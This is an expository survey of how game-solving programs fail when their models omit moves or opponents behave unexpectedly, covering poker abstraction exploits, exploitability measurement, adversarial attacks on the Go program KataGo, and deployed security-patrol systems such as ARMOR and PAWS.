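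Poker is useful for studying omissions because researchers know the full game and, in small versions, can calculate exactly how much an omission weakens a strategy. In *Abstraction for Solving Large Incomplete-Information Games*, Sandholm (2015) argues that modelling any real situation as a game is a kind of abstraction. Sandholm writes that without results linking a model's coarseness to the quality of its strategies, nobody could know "what our game models really have to say about reality".

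### Translating moves that the model lacks

Programmers who use abstraction build a small game and solve it. During play, their program translates each real situation into the small game. This is easy for situations that the small game merges into a group, because the program looks up the group. It is harder when the opponent makes a move that the small game lacks, because the computed strategy contains no response to it.

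Early poker programs treated a bet that wasn't in the model as the nearest bet that was, measured by ratio. Suppose the pot is $10, each player has about $1,000 left, and the model allows only a check, a pot-sized bet, or an all-in bet of everything the player has. The boundary between a pot-sized bet and an all-in bet is √(10 × 1,000), or $100. If a check counts as a bet of $1, the boundary between a check and a pot-sized bet is √(1 × 10), or about $3. The program therefore responds to every bet from $4 to $99 as if it were $10.

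An opponent can exploit this by betting $99 with strong hands and $4 with weak ones. Schnizlein, Bowling and Szafron (2009), in *Probabilistic State Translation in Extensive Games with Large Action Sets*, point out that the opponent doesn't need to know anything else about the program's strategy. They also developed a method that could accurately estimate a program's boundaries within 100 hands.

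The error also carries over into later rounds. If the program calls the $99 bet, the pot grows to $208, but the program keeps playing as if it were $30. It then folds too often to the next large bet because it underestimates the pot it is giving up. Schnizlein and colleagues built an opponent that used this trick without looking at its cards, and it won $27 a hand in a game with a $2 big blind. By comparison, the program that won the previous year's computer poker competition using this kind of translation had beaten the runner-up by $0.22 a hand.

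Their remedy was to choose at random between the two nearest bets in the model, favouring the closer one. The opponent that ignored its cards then lost $5.66 a hand. Another opponent, which bet more with good hands and less with bad ones, still won $1.50 a hand, down from $5.42.

Ganzfried and Sandholm, in *Action Translation in Extensive-Form Games with Large Action Spaces*, showed that the existing translation methods were still highly exploitable. They proposed a formula with several properties that a sensible translation should have. For example, a bet that is in the model should always count as itself, and a small change in a bet should never cause a sudden change in how the program treats it. Let *A* and *B* be the nearest smaller and larger bets in the model, as multiples of the pot. A bet of *x* then counts as *A* with probability

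(*B* − *x*)(1 + *A*) / ((*B* − *A*)(1 + *x*)).

In the example, *A* is 1, *B* is 100 and *x* is 9.9, so the $99 bet counts as a pot bet 17% of the time and as an all-in otherwise. Schnizlein and colleagues' method splits it about evenly between the two.

Most leading competition teams adopted the formula, but Sandholm wrote in 2015 that translation still tended to leave even the best no-limit programs highly exploitable by clever bet sizing. Sandholm notes that the same problem arises with the size of a bid in an auction, an offer in a negotiation or a force in an attack.

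Those are all numbers on a scale, but no formula gives the distance between a truck bomb and a drone. Schnizlein and colleagues compare their method to describing a motorcycle as a mixture of a bicycle and a car. Guards facing a new kind of attack would have to make a similar judgement, and an attacker who could predict that judgement could exploit it.

### Why more detail can make a strategy worse

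Adding the missing moves to the model can make the solver's strategy more exploitable, as Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues (2009) showed in *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games*. They used Leduc hold'em, a poker game with six cards (two jacks, two queens and two kings) in which each player gets one private card and the players share one face-up card. The game is small enough to calculate exploitability exactly.

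The table gives the first player's exploitability in thousandths of a chip per hand when the model allows only certain bets. The full game had 12 bet sizes.

| Bets in the model | Both players restricted | Only the first player restricted | Only the opponent restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-in | 238.0 | 5.7 | 247.7 |
| Pot, all-in | 373.3 | 2.8 | 390.4 |
| Pot, double pot, all-in | 255.4 | 0.4 | 276.1 |
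| Half pot, pot, double pot, all-in | 94.0 | 0.4 | 103.2 |

With both players restricted, adding a pot-sized bet to the simplest model raised exploitability by more than half. Distinguishing more cards could also raise it. In a version of the game with fixed bet sizes, exploitability was 272.2 thousandths of a small bet per hand when the model merged jacks and queens in the private hand, and 359.9 when it kept them apart. Even the least exploitable equilibrium of the more detailed model had an exploitability of 357.7.

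Waugh and colleagues explain the effect with a zero-sum game in which the player chooses a row and the opponent chooses a column. The numbers are the player's payoffs.

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| B | 7 | 10 | 5 | 6 |

In the full game, the player does best by choosing B eight times in nine, which guarantees an average of 5.33. If the model contains only columns a and b, every strategy that plays B at least 62.5% of the time is optimal. In the full game, those strategies guarantee between 3.75 and 5.33. If the model also includes column c, which does well against B, the solver plays B only 55% of the time, and the guarantee in the full game falls to 3.27. This happens because column c makes A look better, while the column that does well against A is still missing from the model.

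Adding moves for the player can do similar damage. If the model contains only row B and column c, the player gets 5. With row A added, the solver always plays A, because A earns 8 against c. In the full game, the opponent can answer with d and hold the player to 0.

The last two columns of the poker table show that leaving out the opponent's moves made the first player much more exploitable than leaving out the first player's own. A first player who could only go all-in was barely exploitable if the solver had considered every bet the opponent could make, but one with all 12 bet sizes was highly exploitable if the solver had considered only a few of the opponent's. The same was true of information. Exploitability was 55.2 thousandths of a small bet when the model let the first player see only whether the shared card matched their own, and 491.0 when it restricted the opponent's view in that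 way instead.

The maximin guarantee still holds when the model leaves out only the player's own moves, though the guaranteed value may be lower than in the full game. Waugh and colleagues prove that, in this case, adding detail to the player's own side never makes the strategy more exploitable. If the model leaves out some of the opponent's moves, the computed value is the worst case over only the opponent moves it includes.

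This suggests that a security planner who wants a maximin guarantee should spend more effort on listing what the attacker can do and see than on refining the patrols. If it is unclear whether the attacker has a certain move, including it is safer, because an unnecessary move may make the patrols too cautious but cannot invalidate the guarantee. If the longer list is still incomplete, the guarantee can still fail, as column c showed. Waugh and colleagues note that in large poker games, including even one player's full set of options usually makes the game too big to solve.

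In practice, more detail usually helps. Sandholm reports that finer abstractions have produced stronger programs in large poker games, and less exploitable ones in the fixed-bet version of Texas hold'em. But researchers learned this by testing strategies in the full game. A planner who has only a model of the conflict cannot check whether a particular refinement helped.

### Strategies tuned to the model

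The probabilities in a mixed strategy depend on which moves the model contains. In Kuhn's poker, for example, the right bluffing rate could change if other bets were available. In *Strategy Purification and Thresholding*, Ganzfried, Sandholm and Waugh (2012) compare this to overfitting in machine learning, where a model fits the quirks of its training data and does worse on new data.

A crude correction called purification replaces the computed probabilities at each decision with the single most likely action. In tests on Leduc hold'em, it improved 19 of 24 strategies computed from simplified models, judged by their results against an equilibrium opponent. Purification would be expected to make the strategies worse if their fine-tuned probabilities were valuable in the full game. The best of the 24 lost 43.8 thousandths of a small bet per hand before purification, and the best afterwards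 lost 1.86 thousandths.

The researchers also generated 1.5 million random zero-sum games with four actions per player and solved each one after removing one action per player. Purification helped in 17% of the games, hurt in 11% and made no difference in the rest.

These tests used an opponent that did not adapt. Against the worst possible opponent, the results were mixed. Purifying one Texas hold'em program lowered its exploitability from 464 to 350 thousandths of a big blind per hand, but purifying another raised it from 235 to 437. Ganzfried and colleagues suggest that the second program may have used a more detailed abstraction, so it had less overfitting to correct. Less random play also reveals more about the player's hidden cards. Purification is therefore risky where attackers study the defence before they act, as they do in many security problems.

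### How Libratus filled the gaps

In the later betting rounds, when an opponent made a bet that was not in its model, Libratus solved the rest of the hand again with that exact bet included, instead of translating it to a bet in the model. This was meant to leave the opponent no better off than if they had chosen the best bet in the model. Brown and Sandholm tested the method on smaller poker games by leaving one of three bet sizes out of the model. Solving for the actual bet produced a strategy less than a tenth as exploitable as the one produced by the leading translation method.

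In the first two rounds, Libratus usually rounded bets to the nearest size in its model, which contained many sizes for those rounds. Each night of the 2017 match, it selected first-round bets that the professionals had used often and were far from any size in the model. It computed responses to several of these bets and, by morning, added the responses that were accurate enough. Brown and Sandholm expected the added responses to work against any opponent because they did not depend on the professionals' other habits.

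The conditions for repair were unusually favourable. The missing bets were legal moves under known rules, so the program could calculate everything that might follow from them. The professionals together played about 6,000 hands a day and every bet was visible, so a weakness could show up in the data on the day they began to exploit it. The program lost only chips while the repair was being prepared.

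Wildlife protection comes fairly close to these conditions. Rangers patrol regularly, poachers return, and a park can survive a bad week of poaching. But rangers may find only some of the snares, so they see less of their opponents' play than Libratus did. Airport security is further from these conditions, because attacks are rare and a single one can be catastrophic.

In war, planners may learn about a move missing from the model only when the enemy uses it, perhaps in the opening attack. They would then have to estimate its effects without a rulebook, and might never face the same situation again. Exercises in which people play the enemy can reveal some missing moves at little risk, but only those the players think of and the exercise allows.

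### Guarantees that require the true game

Kroer and Sandholm, in *A Unified Framework for Extensive-Form Game Abstraction with Bounds*, calculate how much a player could gain by deviating when the players use an abstraction's strategies in the full game. Suppose that no player can gain more than ε′ by deviating in the small game. In the full game, the limit is then

ε = ε′ + error from mapping the full game onto the small one + error from merging situations.

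Both error terms compare payoffs and the probabilities of reaching them. The result applies to games with any number of players, zero-sum or not.

The probabilities matter because merging situations can lower a player's payoff even when every payoff in the model is right. In one of Kroer and Sandholm's examples, chance puts two players in one of two situations. The first player chooses left or right, and the second then decides whether the first gets *v* or nothing. The possible payoffs are identical in both situations, but the second player, who gets nothing either way, rewards left in one and right in the other. A first player who can tell the situations apart always gets *v*, while one who treats them as the same gets *v*/2 on average, whatever they do. The 2τ bound on payoff errors does not cover this loss, because it assumes that the model has the right moves and information.

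Calculating the error terms requires both the full game and the small one. *Small Nash Equilibrium Certificates in Very Large Games*, by Zhang and Sandholm, shows how to bound exploitability while exploring only part of the game. A certificate consists of the explored part, strategies for playing it, and upper and lower bounds on the payoffs in each unexplored branch. If a player can already guarantee a payoff of 3 and an unexplored branch can never give them more than 2, we know without exploring it that entering it would be a mistake.

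In a zero-sum game, the method solves the explored part twice. It first sets every unexplored payoff to the lowest possible value for the first player and takes that player's strategy from the solution. It then sets these payoffs to the highest possible value for the first player, which is the worst case for the opponent, and takes the opponent's strategy. The difference between the game values of the two solutions is an upper limit on the combined exploitability of the two strategies in the full game.

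A certificate can be much smaller than the full game. In an idealised game without hidden information or chance, it needs to include only about the square root of the number of possible endings, or about a million in a game with a trillion. Zhang and Sandholm also found that large games with hidden information often have very small certificates. In one counterexample, two players repeatedly choose heads or tails, and only one of them learns the other's past choices. Any certificate with a tight limit on exploitability then has to include nearly the whole game.

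Finding a certificate also requires a source that can correctly report, for any point in the true game, which player acts, which moves are legal, and bounds on the payoffs that can follow. If the source omits a move available to an attacker, the certificate's bound on exploitability may be wrong.

### When the simulator is the game

Zhang and Sandholm note that the rules of many war games and financial simulations can be accessed only by playing them. A solver can query such a simulator repeatedly, and a certificate can prove that a strategy is hard to exploit in the simulated game. The proof applies to the real conflict only to the extent that the simulator matches it. If the simulator gives the attacker no way to jam the defender's radios, self-play will not produce a strategy that prepares for jamming, however long it runs.

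A programming error can also give a player a move that does not exist. In the example of the guard and two targets from the discussion of payoffs, the defender loses 10 if an attack on target A succeeds and 2 if an attack on target B succeeds. Suppose the simulator updates the guard's position in the wrong order, so that a guard moving between the targets is counted at both. A guard who switches at every step then appears to protect both targets all the time, and the solver reports an expected loss of zero. A real attacker who learns this schedule can attack A whenever the guard is at B, and the defender loses 10. The maximin strategy would have limited the average loss to 1.67.

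The solver is likely to find such an error because it searches for the strategy with the highest payoff in the simulator. It tends to choose moves that the simulator overvalues and avoid those it undervalues, so a simulator that is accurate on average can still be badly wrong about the strategy the solver picks.

Developers can compare the simulator with real events, but guards on past patrols may never have switched posts at every step. To catch this error, developers would have to test the computed strategy outside the simulator.

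## How exploitable finished strategies are and how this is measured

Solvers for large games only approximate an equilibrium, so even with a perfect description of the game, they can produce a strategy that loses heavily to the right opponent.

One cause of exploitability is limited computing time. Rudolph and colleagues tested several solvers that store a separate strategy for every situation instead of using a neural network. The test game was Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, in which the players can't see each other's moves. A win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, so an exploitability of 1 means that a best response wins every game. After 512 rounds of updates, the basic regret-minimization algorithm had an exploitability of 0.011, and an improved version had 0.0004. Fictitious play, an older method in which each player keeps responding to the average of the other's past strategies, had 0.10.

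Neural networks add another kind of error because they have to estimate good play in situations that training never reached. In self-play, the same program plays both sides, so training rarely produces the positions an unusual opponent would create. Such an opponent may win by steering the game into those positions, even with moves that would be poor against anyone else.

### Why winning matches is weak evidence

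A player who always throws rock will win a rock-paper-scissors tournament full of scissors players but lose every time to anyone who throws paper. In poker, too, a strategy's tournament results can be a poor guide to how exploitable it is. In *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011) measured the exploitability of more than three dozen strategies for limit Texas hold'em, which has fixed bet sizes, and found that the less exploitable strategies did not always do better in tournaments.

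The problem also affects developers who use matches to choose between versions of a program. Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, warn that candidates tested against unchanging opponents may specialize in exploiting those opponents' flaws. They therefore make the best candidate the new test opponent whenever progress against the old one levels off. This removes weaknesses that some candidate has learned to exploit, but a blind spot that all the candidates share can survive.

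### Three ways to measure exploitability

With *v* again as the game's value and *u*(*x*, *y*) as the average payoff of strategy *x* against opponent *y*, every particular opponent gives a lower bound on exploitability:

*v* − *u*(*x*, *y*) ≤ exploitability of *x*.

Nobody knows the exact value of a large poker game, but testers don't need it if the players swap seats after each hand, because the advantage of position cancels out and *v* is zero. If an attacker then wins half a big blind per hand, the exploitability is at least half a big blind per hand. If the attacker loses, the bound is negative and therefore uninformative.

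To measure exploitability exactly, a computer calculates the opponent's best response to the strategy being tested. Because that strategy stays fixed, the opponent faces an ordinary decision problem under uncertainty. For each situation the opponent can recognise, the computer calculates the probability of each hidden state, given the fixed strategy. It then works backwards from the end of the game, choosing the action with the highest average payoff in each situation.

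This takes only one pass through the game, but limit hold'em has about 9 × 10<sup>17</sup> states. Johanson and colleagues calculated that a pass would take ten years at three billion states per second. They shortened it by stepping through only the public events (the bets and the face-up cards) and evaluating all possible private hands together at each step. All their measurements together took ten years of processor time, spread over many processors. No-limit hold'em is far too large even for the faster method.

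For such games, researchers can restrict the search to simple counter-strategies. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) introduced local best response, which looks one action ahead and assumes that both players will then check or call until the end of the hand. It has full access to the tested program's action probabilities and uses them to update the likelihood of each hand the program could hold after every action the program takes. For each possible bet, it then calculates how often the program would fold and how often local best response would win if the program did not fold.

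The third approach is to freeze the strategy and train a second program to beat it. This requires no list of the game's states, but the result depends on how well the second program is trained. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) used this approach on Solly, a program for the bluffing game Liar's Poker. In the three-player version, a learning program played against two fixed copies of Solly, and the learner's winnings fell to about 0.25 units per round against later versions of Solly. Solly may have become harder to exploit, or its weaknesses may have become harder for that learner to find, so the paper treats the figure as a lower bound on Solly's exploitability.

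### Poker programs that did worse than folding

Lisý and Bowling tested four programs from the Annual Computer Poker Competition. Two were the University of Alberta's entries from 2013 and 2014, both named Hyperborean. The other two, Slumbot and Act1, came second and third in 2016. The test did not include that year's winner because its developers could not support the test before the paper's deadline. A fifth program, built for comparison, distinguished every card but modeled only pot-sized and all-in bets.

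The table gives the losses in big blinds per hand. A player who folds every hand loses 0.75.

| Program | Loss when the attacker only folds or calls | Largest loss found |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 1.05 | 5.06 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 0.72 | 4.79 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 0.52 | 4.02 |
| Act1 2016 | 0.41 | 3.30 |
| Program that distinguishes every card | −0.42 (the attacker lost) | 2.40 |

Against this attacker, every competition program lost more than four times as much as it would have by folding every hand. In the competition itself, the margin in each match among the top three programs was less than 0.024 big blinds per hand. Act1 was the least exploitable of the four, but it had lost to Slumbot.

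An attacker could cause most of the competition programs' losses with ordinary bets that their models almost always included, so Lisý and Bowling attribute these losses mainly to the way the programs merged different hands. The fifth program was instead vulnerable to bet sizes outside its model. A best response limited to the bets in its model won only 0.09 big blinds per hand, but an attacker using other bet sizes won 2.40.

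The same tests show that a failed attack is weak evidence that a program is safe. Local best response, limited to the fifth program's own bet sizes, lost 0.54 big blinds per hand to it, although the full best response with those bets makes a profit. Small changes to the attack also changed the results greatly. With 56 bet sizes available from the first round, the attacker won 0.57 per hand from Hyperborean 2014. It won 4.68 when the researchers made it check or call through the first two rounds, because it had been betting before it knew enough about the program's hand. A tester who ran only the first version might have concluded that the program was safer than folding every hand.

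These programs predate Libratus, so the figures do not describe it. Libratus solves the later rounds during play, which addresses both of the weaknesses in the audit, but its match results do not show how exploitable it remained. Local best response can test programs that search this way if they can return a strategy for every possible hand within minutes. Since the audit, researchers have developed stronger attacks that exploit Slumbot in the full game too.

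### Exact measurements in larger games

For years, researchers who trained neural networks on hidden-information games usually measured exploitability only in very small games. The most common was Leduc hold'em, which has 936 distinguishable situations. In larger games, they mostly played programs against each other or estimated exploitability.

Rudolph and colleagues wrote software that computes exact exploitability in five games, each with about 6 million to 27 million situations, in under two minutes on ordinary hardware. The first two are Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and Dark Hex. In Dark Hex, played here on a 3×3 board, each player tries to connect two opposite edges without seeing the other's moves. The next two are versions of these games in which a player who tries an occupied cell loses a turn. The fifth is Liar's Dice, a bidding game in which each player has two hidden five-sided dice.

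The study compared seven training methods, testing 50 settings of each in every game with three random seeds, for 5,250 runs. It then reran each method's five best settings in each game with ten new seeds, for another 1,750 runs. The three generic policy gradient methods were the least exploitable overall, although many researchers had expected such methods to fail in hidden-information games. R-NaD, the method behind the Stratego program DeepNash, matched them in a few cases but usually did worse.

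Some of the specialised methods failed almost completely. One of them, policy-space response oracles, builds a pool of strategies by repeatedly training a best response to a mixture of the earlier ones. In each of the four board games, at least half of its settings produced an exploitability above 0.98, close to the worst possible score. In ordinary Dark Hex, where the first player has a strategy that always wins, several settings reached an exact equilibrium with some random seeds but not with others, so a good result from one run does not guarantee a good result from the next.

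The generic methods did not reach equilibrium either. In a separate check, one of them had an estimated exploitability of about 0.14 in Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and 0.20 in the lose-a-turn version of Dark Hex. An exploitability of 0.20 corresponds to an opponent who wins 60% of games and loses 40%. The best solvers that store every situation reached 0.0004 and 0.0006 in the same games, but most games of practical interest are too large for them.

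Results also depended heavily on how strongly training rewarded randomness. The best values were between 0.05 and 0.2, while the defaults in seven widely used software libraries were between 0 and 0.01. A team that trains with the default value may therefore end up with a far more exploitable strategy than the benchmark results suggest.

Rudolph and colleagues caution that four of their five games are similar and that longer training might change the ranking. Preliminary experiments suggested that every method was still improving when the runs stopped.

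*NashDreamer* (2026) uses the same software to test strategies for Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe. It trains the strategies with a learned model of the game but calculates their exploitability in the true game, so the score includes any harm from errors in the model. Planners who have only a model can't calculate this score.

### Attacks on a superhuman Go program

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained adversaries against a frozen copy of KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo had become far stronger than the best humans through self-play. The adversaries could query KataGo's neural network but could make only legal moves.

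Their first adversary exploited the way a game of Go ends. A simple rule about when KataGo could pass stopped this attack in all 1,000 test games. The researchers then trained a second adversary against the patched program, using about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. This adversary also beat the unpatched version in 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than any human. With ten million steps per move, which takes over an hour on a high-end home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

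The adversary loses to amateurs, but it beats KataGo by getting it to form a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stayed above 99% until shortly before the capture, so anyone relying on that estimate would have had almost no warning.

A Go expert on the research team learned the method from the adversary's games and then, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. Other people have since used the approach to beat several other leading Go programs. An attacker may therefore not need a copy of the target program if a similar one is available to study.

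KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its self-play games from positions typical of the attack. The original adversary then won none of 50 games against a newer version. After further training, the adversary won 47% of 400 games against that version at 4,096 search steps per move.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training the program against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the improved program. In the other, they trained a Go program with a different type of neural network, a vision transformer, in case KataGo's architecture caused the vulnerability. They then trained adversaries against each finished program.

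| Defence | Search steps per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training on attack positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Training on attack positions, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on more attack positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

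The defences did make attacks harder. For example, the adversary that won 81% of games against the nine-round program won only 4% when that program used 4,096 search steps. A different adversary achieved the 42% win rate at 65,536 steps, so a program's resistance to one adversary was a poor predictor of its resistance to another.

The defended programs did well against attacks from their training but not against new variants. Most of the successful attacks were again based on ring-shaped groups, which amateurs can easily learn to handle. Changing the network didn't help, so Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself is the cause, because a program that plays only opponents of equal strength may never explore the positions it evaluates wrongly. In the nine-round defence, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as training against them. Finding varied attacks with less computation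 might therefore make this defence work better.

Go has no hidden information, and KataGo's developers did not train it with an equilibrium-finding algorithm, so the win rates against it can't be used to estimate the exploitability of Libratus or the Stratego program Ataraxos. Both Go papers suggest that regret minimization or DeepNash's method might be more robust, but neither tests this. The Go results do show that a program can be far better than any human and still lose almost every game to a weak player who knows its blind spot, even when the game's rules are exact and good play doesn't require randomness.

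### What a record against human experts is worth

A program with low exploitability should rarely lose matches by much, so a record of beating human experts rules out some bad strategies. In Rudolph and colleagues' benchmark, the methods ranked in much the same order by their results against each other as by exploitability. A buyer can therefore reasonably use match results to reject weak programs.

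But the record can't set an upper limit on exploitability. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited these weaknesses before they did. The Ataraxos match involved much less scrutiny.

How much exploitability matters depends on who will face the program. A supplier haggling over a single contract is unlikely to search for its weaknesses, but a military opponent or a criminal group might, especially if it can obtain a copy of the program or observe its strategy for a long time.

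Buyers can get better evidence by asking for an exact measurement on a smaller version of the game, which tests the training method, and the results of serious attacks on the full version, which test the strategy they will use. A failed attack is stronger evidence if the same attack has found weaknesses of known size in other strategies. Lisý and Bowling tested their attack on a player that always calls, which a best response beats by about 50 big blinds per hand. The attack won 49 when it started betting in the third round, but only 34 when it bet from the start.

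The vendor should also repeat the attacks after every change to the program. Rerunning a known attack is not enough to test a patch against it, because a patched version of KataGo passed such tests and then lost to adversaries retrained against it.

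## When the opponent does not behave as modelled

Security planners usually predict how attackers will behave instead of using a maximin strategy, because their games are rarely zero-sum and a defender who knows how attackers choose can do better than the guaranteed minimum. Police have used solvers that work this way since 2007, so patrol scheduling offers the longest record of deployed game solvers.

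### Three systems in the field

Los Angeles International Airport has more roads and terminals than its police can watch at once. In *Deployed ARMOR Protection*, Pita, Jain and colleagues describe ARMOR, a program that began scheduling vehicle checkpoints there in August 2007 and dog patrols that November. ARMOR computes a Stackelberg solution and draws each day's schedule at random from it.

The researchers based the payoffs on what the airport police could tell them. The payoffs depend on the type of attacker, the damage an attack by a given road would do, and the chance that a checkpoint there would catch the attacker, which falls as traffic rises. The game is general-sum, since even a captured attacker may gain from the publicity. For the dog patrols, the police specified four types of attacker, each with its own payoffs and probability. The police had 784 ways to place the dogs, and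 each attacker could choose one of seven terminals or stay away.

ARMOR assumes that every attacker knows the probabilities in the schedule and picks the target that is best for them. Whether attackers know the probabilities may matter less than it seems. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* notes that some attackers will skip costly surveillance, or face undercover officers they can't observe. But under the condition that guarantees the Stackelberg strategy is also a Nash strategy, the defender can use it whether or not the attacker is watching. Even without that condition, random tests found very few cases where the Stackelberg strategy was not a Nash strategy, though such cases became common when an attacker could hit several targets at once. The assumption that attackers choose perfectly has caused more trouble.

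Pita and colleagues first evaluated ARMOR on a computer. With one checkpoint and a particular mix of two attacker types, its schedule scored −1.72, compared with −2.11 for choosing roads with equal probability. On a typical Friday, three dog teams scheduled by ARMOR scored 1.37, while six teams placed uniformly at random scored −1.47. These scores use the model's own payoffs and perfectly rational attackers, so they show that the solver optimised the game it was given. In another test, the schedule hardly changed as the share of one attacker type rose from 10% to 90%. This suggests that misjudging the mix of types would have little effect on the schedule, but it does not test whether the payoffs are correct.

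The evidence from the airport itself is thinner. The police had previously opened each checkpoint on alternate days, a pattern an attacker could have learned in a few days. ARMOR's schedules varied much more, with one checkpoint accounting for 5% of placements in one week and 24% in the next. The police liked the system and spent less time on scheduling, and officers at its checkpoints made several arrests, typically of people driving weapons into the airport. Pita and colleagues add that this was not a controlled experiment, so the schedule may not have been responsible for the arrests.

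Officers could also override ARMOR by forcing or forbidding a checkpoint. Pita and colleagues considered this essential because police may have intelligence that the model lacks. Frequent overrides would replace the computed probabilities with human habits, so ARMOR warned users who forced a very unlikely combination or forbade a very likely one. It didn't stop them from doing so.

*Deployed Security Games for Patrol Planning* (Ordóñez, Tambe and colleagues, 2012) describes a similar program for assigning US air marshals to flights and reports that such systems take substantial work to calibrate to the experts' knowledge. It also reports that the US Coast Guard was using a program called PROTECT to schedule patrols in the port of Boston and was extending it to New York. PROTECT dropped the assumption that the attacker is perfectly rational. According to *Beyond Best Response* (Rahman, Sayed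 and colleagues, 2026), PROTECT was the first field use of quantal response, a model of a fallible player who chooses better actions more often than worse ones.

PAWS applies similar methods to poaching, including in Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda. *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games* (De Nittis and Trovò, 2018) explains that poachers attack more often than terrorists, put less surveillance and effort into each attack, and leave much more data behind. Rangers therefore have more reason to model poachers as fallible, and more evidence for fitting the model.

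To measure whether any of these systems prevents attacks, researchers would need similar sites without the system and enough attacks to count. Airports rarely have either. An attacker who stays away leaves no record, and a rise in arrests could mean better checkpoints or more smuggling. The comparison is easier in wildlife parks, which could randomly assign some areas to the solver's patrols and others to the rangers' usual ones. But poachers might then move from one group of areas to the other, which would make the solver look better or worse than it is.

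### Quantal response

Suppose an attacker's expected payoff from target *j* is *U<sub>j</sub>*. In the standard version of quantal response, the attacker chooses *j* with probability

σ(*j*) = exp(λ*U<sub>j</sub>*) / Σ<sub>*k*</sub> exp(λ*U<sub>k</sub>*),

where the sum runs over all the targets. The number λ measures how reliably the attacker picks the better option. At λ = 0, every target is equally likely. As λ grows, the attacker approaches a best response.

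λ multiplies the payoffs, so its value depends on their units. *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2022) cites estimates of λ from experiments with people, one of 7.6 and others between 4 and 16, when payoffs run from 0 to 1. At λ = 7.6, a person choosing between options worth 1 and 0.9 picks the worse one 32% of the time.

Errors this common can ruin a plan that ignores them. In an example from Wu and colleagues, the follower gets 1 from one action and 0.9 from another, whatever the leader does. A perfectly rational follower always takes the first action, and the leader's best strategy then earns 1.1, while the alternative earns 0.9. But if the follower takes the second action, the first strategy loses 99 and the alternative earns 100. With λ at 7.6, the first strategy loses about 31 on average and the alternative gains about 32.

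The two-target patrol example is a less extreme case. The Stackelberg solution leaves the attacker indifferent between the targets, and its predicted loss of 1.2 for the defender depends on the attacker choosing B. An indifferent quantal attacker picks each target half the time, at any value of λ, so the defender's expected loss is 2.6.

Guarding A very slightly more breaks the tie and leads a perfectly rational attacker to choose B, but it barely affects a quantal attacker because the difference in payoff is so small. To make a quantal attacker with λ = 2 choose B nine times in ten, the defender has to raise A's protection to 0.71. The best level against this attacker is about 0.74.

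| Probability of guarding A | Loss to a perfectly rational attacker | Loss to a quantal attacker (λ = 2) | Highest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 (Stackelberg) | 1.2 | 2.6 | 4.0 |
| 0.74 (best against λ = 2) | 1.48 | 1.54 | 2.6 |
| 0.83 (maximin) | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 |

Here the quantal solution lowers the defender's payoff by 0.28 if the attacker turns out to be perfectly rational, and raises it by more than 1 if the attacker is as fallible as expected. It would also have withstood the 10% error in A's value that made the Stackelberg solution fail.

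A known weakness of the formula is that it treats every option separately, so adding an identical copy of a server raises the predicted chance that the attacker will choose that kind of server. A real attacker may first choose a kind of server and then pick a machine. Rahman and colleagues say an immediate next step is a version of the model that groups similar targets.

### Experiments with people

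Researchers have tested models of attackers by asking people to play the attacker. In the set-up De Nittis and Trovò describe, participants see the probability that each target is guarded, and both sides' rewards and penalties, then choose where to attack.

Quantal response assumes that people correctly calculate each target's expected payoff and then make random errors. A later model, SUQR, replaces the expected payoff with a weighted sum:

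*Û<sub>j</sub>* = *w*<sub>1</sub>*x<sub>j</sub>* + *w*<sub>2</sub>*R<sub>j</sub>* + *w*<sub>3</sub>*P<sub>j</sub>*.

Here *x<sub>j</sub>* is the probability that a guard is present, *R<sub>j</sub>* is the attacker's reward for success and *P<sub>j</sub>* is the penalty for being caught. Researchers choose the weights that make the participants' observed choices most likely. SUQR predicted those choices more accurately than the version that uses expected payoffs.

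A model that predicts attacks accurately can still lead to bad advice. When researchers fitted SUQR to data from poaching experiments, the weight on guards was positive in every experiment, which meant the model described people as attracted to heavily guarded areas. In fact, participants had mostly attacked areas with moderate to very low protection. The defender guarded valuable areas more closely, which may have contributed by making it hard to separate the appeal of the animals from the effect of the guards. A solver using this weight would calculate that extra guards attract attackers, and might move protection away from the places that needed it.

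The researchers responded with a model called SHARP, which accounts for people misjudging probabilities. The fitted curve showed that participants overestimated high probabilities of meeting a guard and underestimated low and medium ones. Prospect theory, the best-known psychological account of risky choice, predicts the opposite pattern. SHARP also accounts for learning between rounds, since participants tended to attack similar targets after a success and avoid similar targets after a failure. A defender who fits a model once and never updates it could therefore be planning for behaviour that the defender's own patrols have since changed.

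MATCH limits the defender's loss when the attacker deviates from the best response, without predicting how the attacker will behave. The defender's extra loss may be at most β times what the attacker gives up by deviating. In the patrol example, suppose the defender guards A with probability *c* and wants the attacker to choose B. An attacker who picks A instead gives up 10*c* − 6, and the defender loses an extra 10 − 12*c*. With β = 1, the two are equal at *c* = 0.73, which gives almost the same protection as the quantal solution without needing an estimate of λ.

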